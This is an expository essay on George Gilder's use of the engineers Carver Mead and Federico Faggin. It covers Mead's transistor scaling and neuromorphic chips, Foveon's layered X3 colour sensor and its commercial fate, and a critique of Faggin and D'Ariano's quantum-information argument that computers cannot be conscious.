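# George Gilder on Carver Mead, Federico Faggin, chips and consciousness

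## Who Gilder, Mead and Faggin are

George Gilder (born 1939) is an American writer on economics and technology who denies that machines can have minds. Carver Mead (born 1934) and Federico Faggin (born 1941) are engineers who helped make the modern computer chip possible. Gilder made Mead the central figure of *Microcosm* (1989), a history of the chip industry, and wrote *The Silicon Eye* (2005) about Foveon, a camera-sensor company that both engineers helped run. Faggin has since argued that consciousness is a quantum phenomenon and that no digital computer can have it.

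Gilder uses Mead and Faggin's authority as engineers to argue that people who understand computers down to the single transistor have no need to see a mind in them. He also uses their careers to argue that chips come from human ideas, so anyone who explains the mind as a kind of computer has mistaken the product for its maker. Mead and Faggin have their own views on these matters, which a reader can't infer from Gilder's use of their names.

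### Consciousness, intelligence, computation and materialism

A system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers use the word qualia for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the hurt of pain. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across a range of tasks, and an observer can test for it from outside. Computation is the step-by-step transformation of symbols by fixed rules, as in a digital computer.

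A system might have one of these without the others. A pocket calculator computes, but it handles only one narrow kind of problem, and almost nobody thinks it feels anything. A newborn baby solves very few problems, yet it presumably feels hunger. A chess program can beat every human player, but that doesn't tell us whether it experiences anything. Analog chips process signals without computing in this strict sense, because they work with continuously varying voltages or currents instead of ones and zeros.

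Different definitions do not prove that two things are separate. Heat and molecular motion are defined differently, but physicists found that heat consists of molecular motion. Many philosophers think that any system running the right computation would be conscious, and someone who denies this needs an argument that goes beyond definitions.

Materialism, the view that mind depends on nothing beyond physical reality, leaves open whether a machine could have a mind. A materialist may believe that experience requires living tissue and that no digital computer can therefore have it, while someone who believes in souls may allow that a machine could have one. Gilder has tended to attack materialism and the belief in thinking machines together, as a single mistake.

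### From supply-side economics to the microchip

Gilder made his name with *Wealth and Poverty* (1981). *George Gilder on the Materialist Superstition*, an admiring profile in The American Spectator, describes how the book made him one of the leaders of supply-side economics, which aims to revive an economy by cutting taxes on income and capital gains and loosening regulation. President Reagan adopted the policy. Kevin Kelly, who interviewed Gilder for the magazine *Wired*, traced his turn to technology to research for the same book, which drew him into the physics of silicon chips and led to *Microcosm*.

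He then became a forecaster with a large following among investors. In the early 1990s he told an audience at Microsoft to expect a "teleputer", a wireless computer as portable as a watch and more powerful than a PC. Mind Matters News' *COSM 2024* quotes him as saying, with some justice, that people now call it the smartphone. His newsletters, the best known being the *Gilder Technology Report*, had 110,000 subscribers at their height. According to a press profile that circulated on the Interesting People mailing list, only the original newsletter survived after the technology bubble burst, with 8,500 subscribers, and a former business partner held a lien on Gilder's house.

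### Carver Mead

Mead earned his degrees at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and taught there for 40 years. In *Carver Mead*, an oral history by David Zierler (2020), Mead said he retired around 1997. He is Caltech's Gordon and Betty Moore Professor Emeritus.

Mead first became known for working out how small a transistor could get. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip, and in the 1960s most engineers expected that crowding more of them into the same space would produce ruinous heat and defects. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, asked Mead whether shrinking would reach a limit when the barriers inside a transistor became thin enough for electrons to leak through. Mead and his students calculated from the physics that there was such a limit, but that transistors could get much smaller than the industry believed before reaching it. Shrinking a transistor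 also reduces the energy it needs each time it switches, because it holds less charge and can run at a lower voltage.

In 1972 they predicted that transistors as small as 0.15 microns would work, at a time when existing ones measured 10 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Electronic Design's *Carver Mead* reports that the industry reached that size in 2000, with a transistor nearly identical to the one Mead had described. Shrinking transistors from 10 microns to 0.15 lets more than 4,000 fit in the area of one.

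Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Gilder's conference publicity presents Mead as the man who named this "Moore's Law". Rachel Courtland, in *Q&A*, an interview for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, says somewhat more cautiously that Mead is widely credited with popularising the phrase.

Chips came to hold thousands of transistors, which skilled workers drew by hand. Mead instead wrote simple computer programs that generated the logic and geometry directly, and he had a working chip by 1971. His students then demanded a course, according to SPIE's *Carver Mead*. After a 1976 seminar at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, he met Lynn Conway, with whom he wrote the textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980). VLSI stands for very large scale integration. The method let people who owned no factory design a complex chip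 and send it out for manufacture, and a whole class of companies now works this way. Mead won the 2022 Kyoto Prize for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Q&A* (2022). He later designed neuromorphic chips, whose circuits copy the way nerve cells process signals, and wrote a book deriving the laws of electromagnetism from the quantum nature of the electron.

### Federico Faggin

Faggin grew up in Vicenza, in northern Italy. In 1960 and 1961, before he studied physics at university, he helped design and build an experimental computer at Olivetti. The slides for a talk on his career, *From Silicon Gate to Microprocessors to AI to Consciousness* (Faggin, 2018), begin with that computer. He moved to California in 1968 to work for Fairchild Semiconductor.

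At Fairchild, Faggin developed silicon-gate technology. The gate is the electrode that turns a transistor on and off. Chip makers had been using metal gates, which they added late in the process and had to position with a margin for error. Silicon survives the heat of the later manufacturing steps, so the gate can be laid down first and serve as a stencil for the regions on either side, which aligns the parts automatically. Fairchild's first commercial chip with silicon gates ran five times as fast as the metal-gate version it replaced. The Computer History Museum's *Federico Faggin* describes the technology as the basis of all modern CMOS chips, the dominant kind.

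Intel hired Faggin in 1970 to develop a set of four chips ordered by Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker. One of the chips was to hold a complete central processor, and nobody already at Intel could do the work. The schedule gave Faggin less than six months. "My jaw dropped," he said. Mind Matters News' *How Federico Faggin Put the Computer's Brain on a Chip* (2022) describes the project, including the 70- to 80-hour weeks that followed. Intel advertised the processor, the 4004, in November 1971. It was the first commercial microprocessor and sold for about 60 dollars.

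Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor of Intel, with Masatoshi Shima of Busicom, worked out the microprocessor's architecture and instruction set. Faggin, with Shima's help, turned their design into a working chip, which required both silicon gates and a new way of laying out logic circuits. Writers sometimes call Faggin the inventor of the microprocessor, but this oversimplifies how the work was divided.

Faggin left Intel in 1974 to found Zilog, whose Z80 processor ran many early home computers. In 1986 he and Mead founded Synaptics to build analog chips modeled on neural networks, but the company ended up supplying touchpads to laptop makers. Faggin's work on neural networks there led him to ask whether anyone could build a conscious computer. In 2011 he and his wife set up the Federico and Elvia Faggin Foundation to support research on consciousness. The foundation's timeline lists his later books,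 including *Irriducibile* (2022), published in English as *Irreducible* in 2024.

Mead and Faggin worked together at Synaptics and then Foveon, which is how both became subjects of the same Gilder book. Mead has endorsed Gilder as a historian. In a reminiscence of the physicist Richard Feynman on the website of COSM, the technology conference that Gilder designed, Mead recalled telling an unwilling industry that smaller would be cheaper, and added that Gilder's *Microcosm* is the best account of the story. His endorsement covers the economics of chips but not the book's philosophy.

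### *Microcosm* and the overthrow of matter

In *George Gilder on the Invisible Microcosm and the Overthrow of Physics*, an extract from the opening pages, Gilder divides the world into a macrocosm, the visible domain of matter under classical physics, and a microcosm, the invisible domain under quantum physics. He places common sense in the macrocosm and says it serves what he calls the materialist superstition, "the belief that we live in a world of solid phenomena" linked mechanically by cause and effect. He concludes that physics has overthrown matter, pointing out that an atom is mostly empty and that a single electron can pass through two holes in a screen at once.

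Gilder's physics is sound enough for a popular book, but it does not count against materialism as philosophers of mind understand it. His examples refute the view that the world is made of tiny billiard balls. An electron with no definite position is still a physical thing, and a materialist can accept the quantum description of it in full. To conclude that mind stands above matter, Gilder needs a further premise about how quantum physics relates to experience, such as the one Faggin offered decades later.

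Gilder was already citing Mead in support of his views on mind and matter in 1989. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Excerpt From 'Microcosm'*, he declares matter "subordinate to mind and spirit" and cites Mead for the idea that the universe offers infinite degrees of freedom. He then moves directly to the "freedom and faith" that he says made the computer possible. In physics, though, a degree of freedom is only an independent way in which a system can vary. A system can have an enormous number of them without being able to choose anything, as the gas in a bottle does.

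Gilder and Mead also differ in temperament. Gilder wrote that quantum theory "simply does not make sense" and took this as a sign that common sense is wrong. Mead, who as a boy toured the power plant where his father worked, told Zierler that electricity had never seemed mysterious to him: "It just works and it works like this."

According to Kirkus Reviews (1989), in *Microcosm* Gilder accused designers who clung to the standard computer, which handles one item at a time through a central processor, of the "materialist" fallacy that they could outdo the human brain with a logical machine. He made this complaint more than thirty years before the present argument over AI. It was narrower than his later complaint, because the book's heroes include engineers who were trying to imitate the brain with parallel and analog circuits, and Mead was the chief of them.

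Gilder has also changed what he means by "the materialist superstition." In the prologue to a 2012 edition of *Wealth and Poverty*, he uses it for the belief that wealth consists of fixed things that a government can seize and share out. He argues that wealth consists of ideas and habits of mind. Someone could agree with him about wealth and still think that the mind is the brain at work.

Reviewers mostly admired the history and disliked the rest. Even the management scholar Steven Postrel, who shared most of Gilder's economic views, had reservations. His review for *Reason*, *Lives of the Silicon Saints*, praised the account of the industry as superb but complained that "passionate, if irrelevant, assertions" about free will, the brain and faith kept interrupting it. Postrel thought these passages felt tacked on because a novelist friend, whom Gilder thanks in the acknowledgments, had persuaded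 him to put physics and philosophy at the heart of the book. He also found the storytelling religious, since the chapter that introduces Mead is titled "The Prophet" and Gilder treats the industry's history as the working out of "Mead's Laws". *Kirkus* called Gilder a grand storyteller but described his discovery of God in the microcosm as "the far side of too much". A hostile review in *Chronicles* called this the "most maniacal of his books" but commended the clarity of the opening chapters on quantum physics.

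### The Discovery Institute and COSM

In 1990 Gilder helped found the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle. The institute promotes intelligent design, the claim that life shows the work of a designing intelligence and that undirected evolution cannot account for it. Crisis Magazine's *Cloud Computing*, a critical essay from a Catholic point of view, connects intelligent design with *Microcosm* because Gilder places mind above matter in both, and he makes the connection himself. In *One on One*, an interview for the *Jerusalem Post*, Ruthie Blum Leibowitz introduced him as a man who finds intelligent design in economics, microchips and biology. The institute has also taken up dualism, the doctrine that the mind is a different substance from the brain, as a critic complained in NeuroLogica Blog's *Reports of the Demise of Materialism Are Premature*.

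The institute's Walter Bradley Center publishes Mind Matters News, a website on artificial intelligence that asks readers for support in the name of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". The site's editors and the organisers of COSM work for an institution that has already decided that humans are exceptional, though this does not make the site's arguments wrong.

COSM is the Discovery Institute's annual technology conference. The institute credits Gilder with conceiving it and held the sixth in November 2025 in Scottsdale, Arizona, after five in the Seattle area. The speakers' views differ. COSM's *2025 Speakers* lists both Faggin and Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to surpass human intelligence, among past keynote speakers. In his welcome note on the same page, Gilder asks, "Are we ourselves ultimately matter or mind?", and answers that the mood is shifting toward mind.

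Faggin appeared at Gilder's COSM conference on the evening of 10 November 2022, in a session titled "On the Shoulders of Giants: Celebrating the Internet Pioneers". According to the archived programme on the COSM website, the journalist Maria Teresa Cometto interviewed him, and a video of Mead's Kyoto Prize speech followed. Faggin's *Irriducibile* had come out in Italy that year, but Mind Matters News' *Celebrating an Internet Pioneer* (2023) says the interview covered his background and how he came to design the microprocessor, and does not mention consciousness. On that description, the conference honoured Faggin as an engineer, and the session is not evidence that he presented his theory there.

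Mead comes back every year to close the meeting, where the organisers say he "crowns the discussion with his sage reflections". His reported remarks there have little to do with machine minds. In 2022 he spoke about how technology can help individuals make a difference in society, and Mind Matters News' *George Gilder* quotes him praising the audience for arguing "because we want to get to the truth". COSM's *2026 Agenda* scheduled him for the last ten minutes before Gilder's farewell, with Gilder introducing him, and did not list Faggin.

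## The Silicon Eye and the Foveon sensor

Foveon, the subject of *The Silicon Eye*, was a company in Santa Clara, California, that made an unusual sensor for digital cameras. The idea behind Gilder's book is older than the company. Around 1980, Mead came to believe that engineers could learn something basic from the brain about how to compute, and he spent the next decade trying to build chips that worked like the brain. Gilder saw the camera sensor as the first step in carrying out that programme.

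### Mead's case for copying the nervous system

In his 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, Mead began his argument with energy. A typical microprocessor then did about 10 million operations a second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. Mead estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and that a pulse reaches each of them about ten times a second. If each pulse counts as an operation, the brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second on a few watts, or about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. On these rough figures, the brain was a billion times as efficient as the chip. Mead expected digital chips to improve by another factor of 100 before they reached physical limits, but a digital machine that matched one brain would still need 10 megawatts.

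Switching a transistor took only a millionth of the energy of a full digital operation, so the transistors themselves were not the problem. Mead attributed a factor of about 100 to charging the wires between transistors, and the other factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that a digital circuit switches for one operation. He proposed using the physics of the device for arithmetic. When two wires meet, their currents add up without any adding circuit. The current through a transistor also rises exponentially with voltage over a wide range, much as the current through a nerve membrane does. An analog chip can use both effects directly, whereas a digital chip has to build addition and multiplication from operations on ones and zeros.

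Misha Mahowald, who came to Mead's laboratory as a biology student, applied this to vision in her silicon retina. She started from a description of the eye that the physicist Ernst Mach gave in 1868. If *u* is the light falling on a point of the retina, Mach wrote, the brightness *v* that a person sees there is

*v* = *u* − *m*(∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*²),

where *m* is a constant. The expression in brackets is positive when the surroundings are brighter than the point, so bright surroundings make a point look darker.

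On Mahowald's chip, each light detector feeds one node of a hexagonal grid, and resistors join that node to its six neighbours. The voltage at the node settles at an average of the light in the area, weighted toward nearby detectors. An amplifier outputs the difference between the detector's reading and this average. The difference is close to zero in the middle of an evenly lit wall and large at its edge. The chip therefore picks out edges and works across a huge range of brightness without a program.

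Mead was confident that this approach could go far. "I do not believe that there is any magic in the nervous system," he wrote. He held that electronics could emulate everything the nervous system does, once engineers understood the principles by which it processes information. That is a large condition, since he also wrote that even the simplest brains compute "in ways we do not understand". His claim rules out the idea that brains owe their abilities to some ingredient that electronics can't reproduce. But it is a claim about processing, and someone could accept it and still doubt that an electronic nervous system would feel anything.

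### From Synaptics to Foveon

Before Synaptics turned to touchpads, it built a chip that read the characters along the bottom of paper cheques, with part of a neural network built into the circuit. Gilder covers the chip and the touchpads before turning to Foveon, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Silicon Eye*.

Mead, Richard Lyon, Richard Merrill and several others founded Foveon in 1997 as an offshoot of Synaptics and the chip maker National Semiconductor. They named it after the fovea, the small central part of the retina that people use for reading. Faggin was one of the company's first directors and later ran it. Foveon's first cameras measured every colour at every point, but they needed a glass prism to split the light into three beams and a separate sensor chip for each beam.

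Merrill worked out how to do it with one chip. He had come from National Semiconductor, and he adapted a memory-chip process that nests regions of silicon inside one another at three depths. The Royal Photographic Society gave its 2005 Progress Medal jointly to Merrill, Mead and Foveon's chief scientist, Lyon, for developing the result, the X3.

### How the X3 separates colours

A plain silicon detector responds to light of any visible colour, so it can't tell colours apart. Makers of ordinary sensors therefore cover each detector with a tiny red, green or blue filter. In the usual pattern, which Bryce Bayer patented in the 1970s, half the filters are green, a quarter are red and a quarter are blue. Each detector measures one colour, and software in the camera calculates the other two from neighbouring detectors, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are calculated. Fine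 repeating patterns, such as woven cloth, can cause the software to add false colours. The filters also block about two thirds of the light, according to PetaPixel's explainer *Foveon*.

The X3 has no such filters, because silicon absorbs different colours at different depths, as Lyon (2003) explained in a set of conference slides. Light fades exponentially in silicon, and its intensity at depth *x* is *I*₀e^(−*x*/*d*), where *I*₀ is the intensity at the surface and *d* is the absorption depth, where 37 per cent of the light is left. The absorption depth is about 0.4 microns for blue light with a wavelength of 450 nanometres, about 1.5 microns for green light at 550 nanometres and about 3.5 microns for red light at 650 nanometres.

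Foveon put three detectors on top of one another at every point in the sensor. The light frees electrons where the silicon absorbs it, and the detector at that depth collects them. If the boundaries between the detectors lay at 0.4 and 2 microns, to take round numbers, the formula gives these shares:

| Light | Top detector | Middle detector | Bottom detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (450 nm) | 63% | 36% | 1% |
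| Green (550 nm) | 23% | 50% | 26% |
| Red (650 nm) | 11% | 33% | 56% |

Each detector picks up more than one colour. But red, green and blue each produce a different pattern across the three detectors, so the camera can calculate the amount of each colour from the three readings.

*History and Future of Electronic Color Photography* (Lyon, 2004), a lecture to a photography class at Berkeley, compares the X3 to Kodachrome, the film that recorded colours in stacked layers, and the colour-mosaic sensor to the Autochrome, a glass plate of the 1900s covered with dyed grains of potato starch. Both comparisons are good. The comparison with an eye is weaker, because the human fovea is itself a mosaic, in which each cone cell has one colour response. The X3 also has nothing like the retina's circuit for comparing a point with its surroundings, so the title of Gilder's book fits Mahowald's chip better.

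### Three million pixels or ten million

The first camera with an X3 sensor was the Sigma SD9 of 2002, which Discover magazine priced at $1,800. Its sensor had 2,268 by 1,512 sites, or about 3.43 million, and took three readings at each, for a total of about 10.29 million. Foveon counted the SD9 as a 10.2-megapixel camera.

Lyon defended the figure by pointing out that "pixel" had two accepted meanings. It could mean a picture element, the full set of red, green and blue values at one point of an image, or a single light detector with its readout circuit. The SD9 had 3.4 million picture elements and 10.2 million detectors. Makers of mosaic cameras were already counting detectors, although each detector supplied only one of a picture element's three color values, so Foveon had some reason to do the same.

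Buyers, however, use megapixels to judge how much detail a camera records, and three detectors in the same spot can't distinguish more points than one. Lyon estimated that the X3 had 1.4 times the resolution of a mosaic sensor in brightness and twice the resolution in colour. If these gains apply both horizontally and vertically, the SD9 matched a mosaic camera of about 7 megapixels for detail in brightness and one of about 14 for detail in colour. Ten megapixels is between the two, but people see fine detail mostly through differences in brightness, so 7 is the better guide to how sharp the pictures looked.

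### The cost in noise

In theory, the X3 should have done well in poor light. A sensor without filters collects about three times as much light, and because random variation grows only with the square root of the amount of light, the signal-to-noise ratio should be 1.7 times as high. PetaPixel's *Sigma Is Finally Making Progress With Its Full Frame Foveon Sensor* (2026) gives this calculation and adds that Foveon sensors fall short of it in practice. In 2014 Foveon's general manager, Shri Ramaswami, admitted that their images were noisier than those from conventional sensors. The structures between the layers may waste some light, and the processing needed to separate pure colours from mixed readings probably adds noise.

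That processing involves subtraction, which makes noise worse. Suppose two detectors read 100 and 80, each with a random error of about 5. The difference is 20, but because independent errors do not cancel, its error is about 7. That is 35 per cent of the difference, compared with an error of around 5 per cent in each reading.

In *Operation and performance of a color image sensor with layered photodiodes*, Gilblom, Yoo and Ventura (2003) reported excellent colour, without the false colours common with filter mosaics, at film speeds equivalent to ISO 100 to 400. That range suits daylight but is low for a dim room.

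### Gilder's forecasts and the reviews

According to the book's subtitle, Foveon "aims to make all current computers, cameras, and cell phones obsolete". This describes an ambition and shouldn't be judged as a prediction. Gilder's predictions are in the text, where he wrote that Foveon could do for the camera what Intel had done for the computer, "Reduce it to a chip and make it ubiquitous". Publishers Weekly noted that he regarded this success as inevitable.

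He also wrote that computers could search the whole Library of Congress, "But they cannot see." Two human eyes recognising a face in a crowd across an airport lobby, he claimed, did more image processing than all the world's supercomputers together. Mead's group had been saying something similar for years. *Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits* (1989), by Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues including Mahowald and Mead, observed that animals routinely recognise speech and judge visual motion, tasks that were too hard for the most powerful computers.

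Gilder predicted that Foveon's colour imaging would be the first analog step in a process ending in "simulating ever larger reaches of the human brain" and in a new global consciousness. Laser Focus World's *George Gilder eyes the future, and it’s analog* (2005), a review by a journalist who had known Gilder since the 1980s, quoted this passage and added "Phew!" The reviewer found the book even more gushing than Gilder's usual writing and "wouldn't bet the farm on Foveon, just yet". Only three companies had licensed Foveon's X3 sensor: Sigma, the industrial camera maker Hanvision and a much-reduced Polaroid. The large Japanese camera makers were mass-producing conventional sensors and had little reason to invest in an untried one.

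The Publishers Weekly reviewer was kinder, calling Gilder a competent and eloquent guide and enjoying the portraits of Merrill and Mahowald, but warned that some readers would find Foveon's story only half-fulfilled. The reviewer's commercial doubts have proved more accurate than Gilder's confidence. But Tomkins (2002) shared Gilder's enthusiasm when Foveon announced the X3 in February 2002, writing in *Foveon*, a report for a camera-review website, that it had the potential to turn digital imaging on its head.

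Subscribers to Gilder's newsletter might have taken the book as a tip, but Foveon was privately held, so they couldn't buy its shares on an exchange. The closest alternative was stock in National Semiconductor or Synaptics.

### What became of the sensor

Foveon tried to reach ordinary buyers. In the summer of 2004, Polaroid released a camera with an X3 sensor for about $400, which MIT Technology Review's *Digital Image Sensor* (2004) described as the first outside the professional market. The big manufacturers did not adopt the sensor, and Sigma bought Foveon in November 2008, while Faggin was chief executive. Merrill died the same year. Sigma kept making cameras with Foveon sensors and named one after him, but it closed the California operation at the end of 2020 and moved the work to Japan.

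In 2018 Sigma announced a full-frame Foveon sensor, the size of a frame of 35-millimetre film, but it has yet to produce one. Sigma explained in a letter to customers, *An update about our sensor development project*, that a critical flaw had kept the first design out of mass production and that it had ended its contract with the manufacturer. It then started on a new design. In 2022 Sigma's chief executive, Kazuto Yamaki, divided the work into three stages: simulation, tests on a small prototype, and tests on a full-size one. He said that the project had reached the second stage and that he hoped to have the sensor ready by the end of that year.

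It was still in the second stage four years later. In early 2025, PetaPixel's *Sigma’s Ambitious Full-Frame Foveon Dreams Look More Uncertain* (2025) reported that Yamaki would not guarantee that the sensor would ever reach the market. That October, his engineers were still designing the individual pixel and had not begun on the sensor as a whole, according to PetaPixel's *Sigma Says Full-Frame Foveon Sensor Still in Development, But It’s Not Close* (2025). In March 2026, Yamaki told PetaPixel that they had narrowed down the causes of the trouble, which was mainly noise, and might reach the final stage that spring or summer. Photo Rumors' *The Sigma Foveon full-frame sensor development is still ongoing* (2026) relates that he still could not promise good news about a product soon. Sigma depends on other companies' production lines, so each round of corrections takes a long time.

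Meanwhile, Sigma builds its new cameras around conventional sensors. The Sigma Bf has one, according to Digital Camera World's *We have never designed a sensor before by ourselves*. In October 2026 the company announced the FP2, which has a standard 24.5-megapixel CMOS sensor, according to Stout's *Sigma FP2*.

Gilder was right that the camera would shrink to a chip and turn up everywhere, but phone makers built those cameras with colour-mosaic sensors. As those sensors gained more and smaller detectors, the missing colour values mattered less, so the X3's main advantage shrank.

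### How computers learned to see

Computers also learned to recognise what is in a picture, using digital chips. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, a review in memory of Mahowald, Mead (2022) recalled that the first issue of the journal *Neural Computation*, in 1989, contained two separate lines of research. One group trained neural networks as programs on general-purpose computers. Mead's own group built low-power chips that processed sensory signals as an animal does. By 2022 the first approach was central to industrial computing, while the second had "only recently seen commercial development".

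The turning point was a 2012 contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that they had trained on 1.2 million labelled images. Training took about six days on two graphics processors, digital chips developed for video games. The network's error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. It used ordinary digital photographs and a great deal of computation, without a silicon retina or a three-layer sensor.

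This overturned Gilder's claim that computers cannot see, at least in the sense he gave it in 2005. His evidence concerned face recognition and amounts of image processing, both of which an observer can test from outside. If he had meant that computers have no visual experience, neither AlexNet nor the airport example would have been evidence for or against his claim.

Mead's comparison of energy efficiency is also less compelling now. In *More than MACs*, a review of neuromorphic engineering, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fall below that range, but some that use low-precision numbers reach the bottom of it. The 1990 microprocessor in Mead's comparison performed 10 million operations per second per watt, so the best digital chips have improved more than 100,000-fold,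 while he expected a factor of 100. The two kinds of operation are not strictly comparable, since a low-precision multiplication is simple. Modern estimates of the brain's efficiency are also much lower than Mead's.

The brain still has a large advantage in memory and learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that it stores at least 200 times as much as the largest of those chips, and it keeps learning while it works, which today's AI models do only to a limited extent. Mead still thinks analog chips could help. He calculated in 2022 that one built to run an already trained network might use 10,000 times less power than a digital equivalent, though engineers had by then tried the idea only on a small scale. Analog signals also pick up noise at every step, and manufacturers have spent decades tuning their factories for digital circuits.

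## Faggin's argument that computers cannot be conscious

While Mead was building chips that worked like nerves, Faggin, his partner at Synaptics, was reading neuroscience for the company's work on neural networks. He noticed that the textbooks never mentioned consciousness. They described a taste as a set of electrical signals, and he couldn't see how signals alone could produce the taste. In his 2018 slides, Faggin recalled thinking as an engineer that if consciousness emerges from complex systems, he should be able to build a conscious computer. Within about a year he had decided this was impossible.

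### From Lake Tahoe to *Irreducible*

In December 1990, on a skiing holiday at Lake Tahoe, Faggin woke in the night and felt an intense love coming out of him as a white light. The light exploded, and everything seemed to consist of it. He told Gault and Clark (2022), in *Consciousness as the Ground of Being*, that he felt he was both the observer and the thing observed. Over the next 20 years he tried therapy, many kinds of meditation and a ten-year course at what he calls a psycho-spiritual school, while still working in business.

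Faggin set up his foundation because he found no research money for anyone who started from the hypothesis that consciousness is an irreducible property of nature. In an extract from his book *Irreducible*, published in IONS's *Explore Federico Faggin’s New Book Irreducible* (2024), he argues that if known physics were complete, people would be as unconscious as computers. Since people do taste wine and smell roses, he concludes that known physics is incomplete. But his only evidence is that no scientist can yet explain how nerve signals produce a smell, which doesn't prove that no explanation exists.

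Faggin reached his conclusion some thirty years before he published the quantum physics to support it. In an interview from about 2011, Intel Free Press' *Microprocessor Pioneer Frederico Faggin On*, he already doubted that computers, "quantum or not", could rival human intelligence, but he based this on intuition, will, imagination and creativity, not on quantum theory. The physics therefore has to be judged on its own merits, because a feeling of being one with the universe can't show whether a brain produced that feeling.

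### From privacy to quantum states

Faggin worked out the theory with Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano, a physicist at the University of Pavia who derives quantum theory from principles about information. In *Hard Problem and Free Will*, D'Ariano and Faggin (2020) begin with what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, the question of why experience accompanies the brain's processing at all. They postulate that a system experiences its own information from within, rather than trying to explain experience in terms of something simpler. They then ask what kind of information this must be.

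D'Ariano and Faggin start from the privacy of experience. Someone in love can say "I love you", but nobody else can inspect the feeling to find what the words leave out. They assume that no instrument could ever change this. They reason that if nobody can share a piece of information, nobody can copy it. They also reason that nobody can read it without disturbing it, because anyone who could would be able to read it repeatedly, learn everything about it and make duplicates. Only classical information, the kind in a book or a computer file, can always be read without being disturbed. They conclude that experience must consist of nonclassical information, and they choose quantum information as the best-understood kind.

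D'Ariano and Faggin also argue that experience is definite, meaning that a person has one particular experience at a time, even if outsiders can only guess at it. Similarly, a coin that has been tossed and covered already lies one way up, though an onlooker can say only that heads and tails are equally likely. In quantum theory, a pure state is the fullest description of a system that the theory allows, while a mixed state can express an observer's uncertainty about which pure state the system is in. They identify experience with a pure state and outside knowledge of it with a state that is generally mixed.

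Quantum systems can also become entangled, meaning they have a joint pure state although none has its own. D'Ariano and Faggin use this to explain how simple qualia combine. Entangling "red and pointing up" with "green and pointing down" would produce a new quale, different from any colour paired with any direction. Entanglement also determines the boundaries between minds in their theory, because when two systems are entangled, only the whole can be conscious.

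A digital computer does not meet the privacy requirement, because an engineer can stop it, read every bit in its memory and load the same bits into another machine. In a podcast interview with the manufacturing-technology company Lumafield, Faggin said that only quantum information can represent feelings and that it is "really silly" to think a computer can be conscious.

### One quantum bit

The physics behind this argument already appears in the smallest quantum system, the quantum bit or qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit's pure state is

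|ψ⟩ = cos(*θ*/2)|0⟩ + e^(i*φ*) sin(*θ*/2)|1⟩,

where the angles *θ* and *φ* vary continuously, like the latitude and longitude of a point on a globe. Writing down both angles exactly would generally take infinitely many digits.

A measurement gives 0 with probability cos²(*θ*/2) and otherwise gives 1. If *θ* is 60 degrees, the result is 0 three times in four. The experimenter gains one bit, and the qubit changes to the state |0⟩ or |1⟩ that matches the result, so a second measurement reveals nothing more about the original angles. Measuring in another direction would give information about *φ*, but the experimenter has only one chance with each qubit. Holevo's theorem generalises this limit to *n* qubits, which yield at most *n* ordinary bits when measured.

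With many copies of the qubit, the experimenter could measure in several directions and estimate both angles. But the no-cloning theorem rules out making those copies from a single unknown original. The theorem follows from the linearity of quantum theory, which means a process acts on a combination of states by acting on each part and combining the results.

Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly onto a blank qubit, producing |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|1⟩. If someone gives it the state *α*|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩, linearity forces it to produce

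*α*|0⟩|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩|1⟩.

Two real copies would instead be

(*α*|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩)(*α*|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩) = *α*²|0⟩|0⟩ + *αβ*|0⟩|1⟩ + *αβ*|1⟩|0⟩ + *β*²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two results match only if *α* or *β* is zero, which means the qubit was an ordinary 0 or 1. This is why computers can copy files perfectly but no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown qubit.

D'Ariano and Faggin think these limits explain why people can report so little of what they experience. They say that after looking at an unfamiliar scene for one second, a person can answer only about a dozen yes-or-no questions about it better than chance. In their theory, the experience is a rich quantum state, and memory, which is classical, keeps only a few bits of it.

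### Where the argument goes beyond the theorems

Both theorems are proved, but neither is about experience. The argument connects them to experience by postulating that a system feels its own state. D'Ariano and Faggin admit that this may look ad hoc and reply that physicists also had to introduce mass and electric charge without deriving them from anything simpler. But physicists accepted mass and charge because they could use them to predict how things move. The new postulate, as D'Ariano and Faggin say themselves, leaves physics unchanged, so physicists don't have that reason to accept it. Other theorists have connected experience to quantum physics differently. *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025), for example, builds its theory on quantum states and events.

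The argument from privacy also uses "sharing" in two senses. Nobody else can share my toothache in the sense of feeling it, and nobody can share an unknown qubit's state in the sense of finding out everything about it. The no-cloning theorem concerns only the second sense. Even in a classical world, a dentist with a perfect description of my nerves would not feel my toothache, so experience could be private without any quantum physics. Even if experiences and quantum states were private in exactly the same sense, they could still be different things, and the fact that nobody can copy a single photon's unknown polarisation gives no reason to think the photon feels anything.

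Quantum states aren't always secret, either. A physicist who prepares a qubit at 60 degrees knows its state completely and can prepare a thousand more like it. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest that a conscious system similarly uses attention to prepare its state repeatedly, so that memory can store it better. They calculate that the best possible average match between the original state and the recalled one is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *d*), where *M* is the number of copies and *d* is 2 for a single qubit. One copy allows a match of 67 per cent and ten allow 92 per cent, and an outsider with those ten copies could do equally well.

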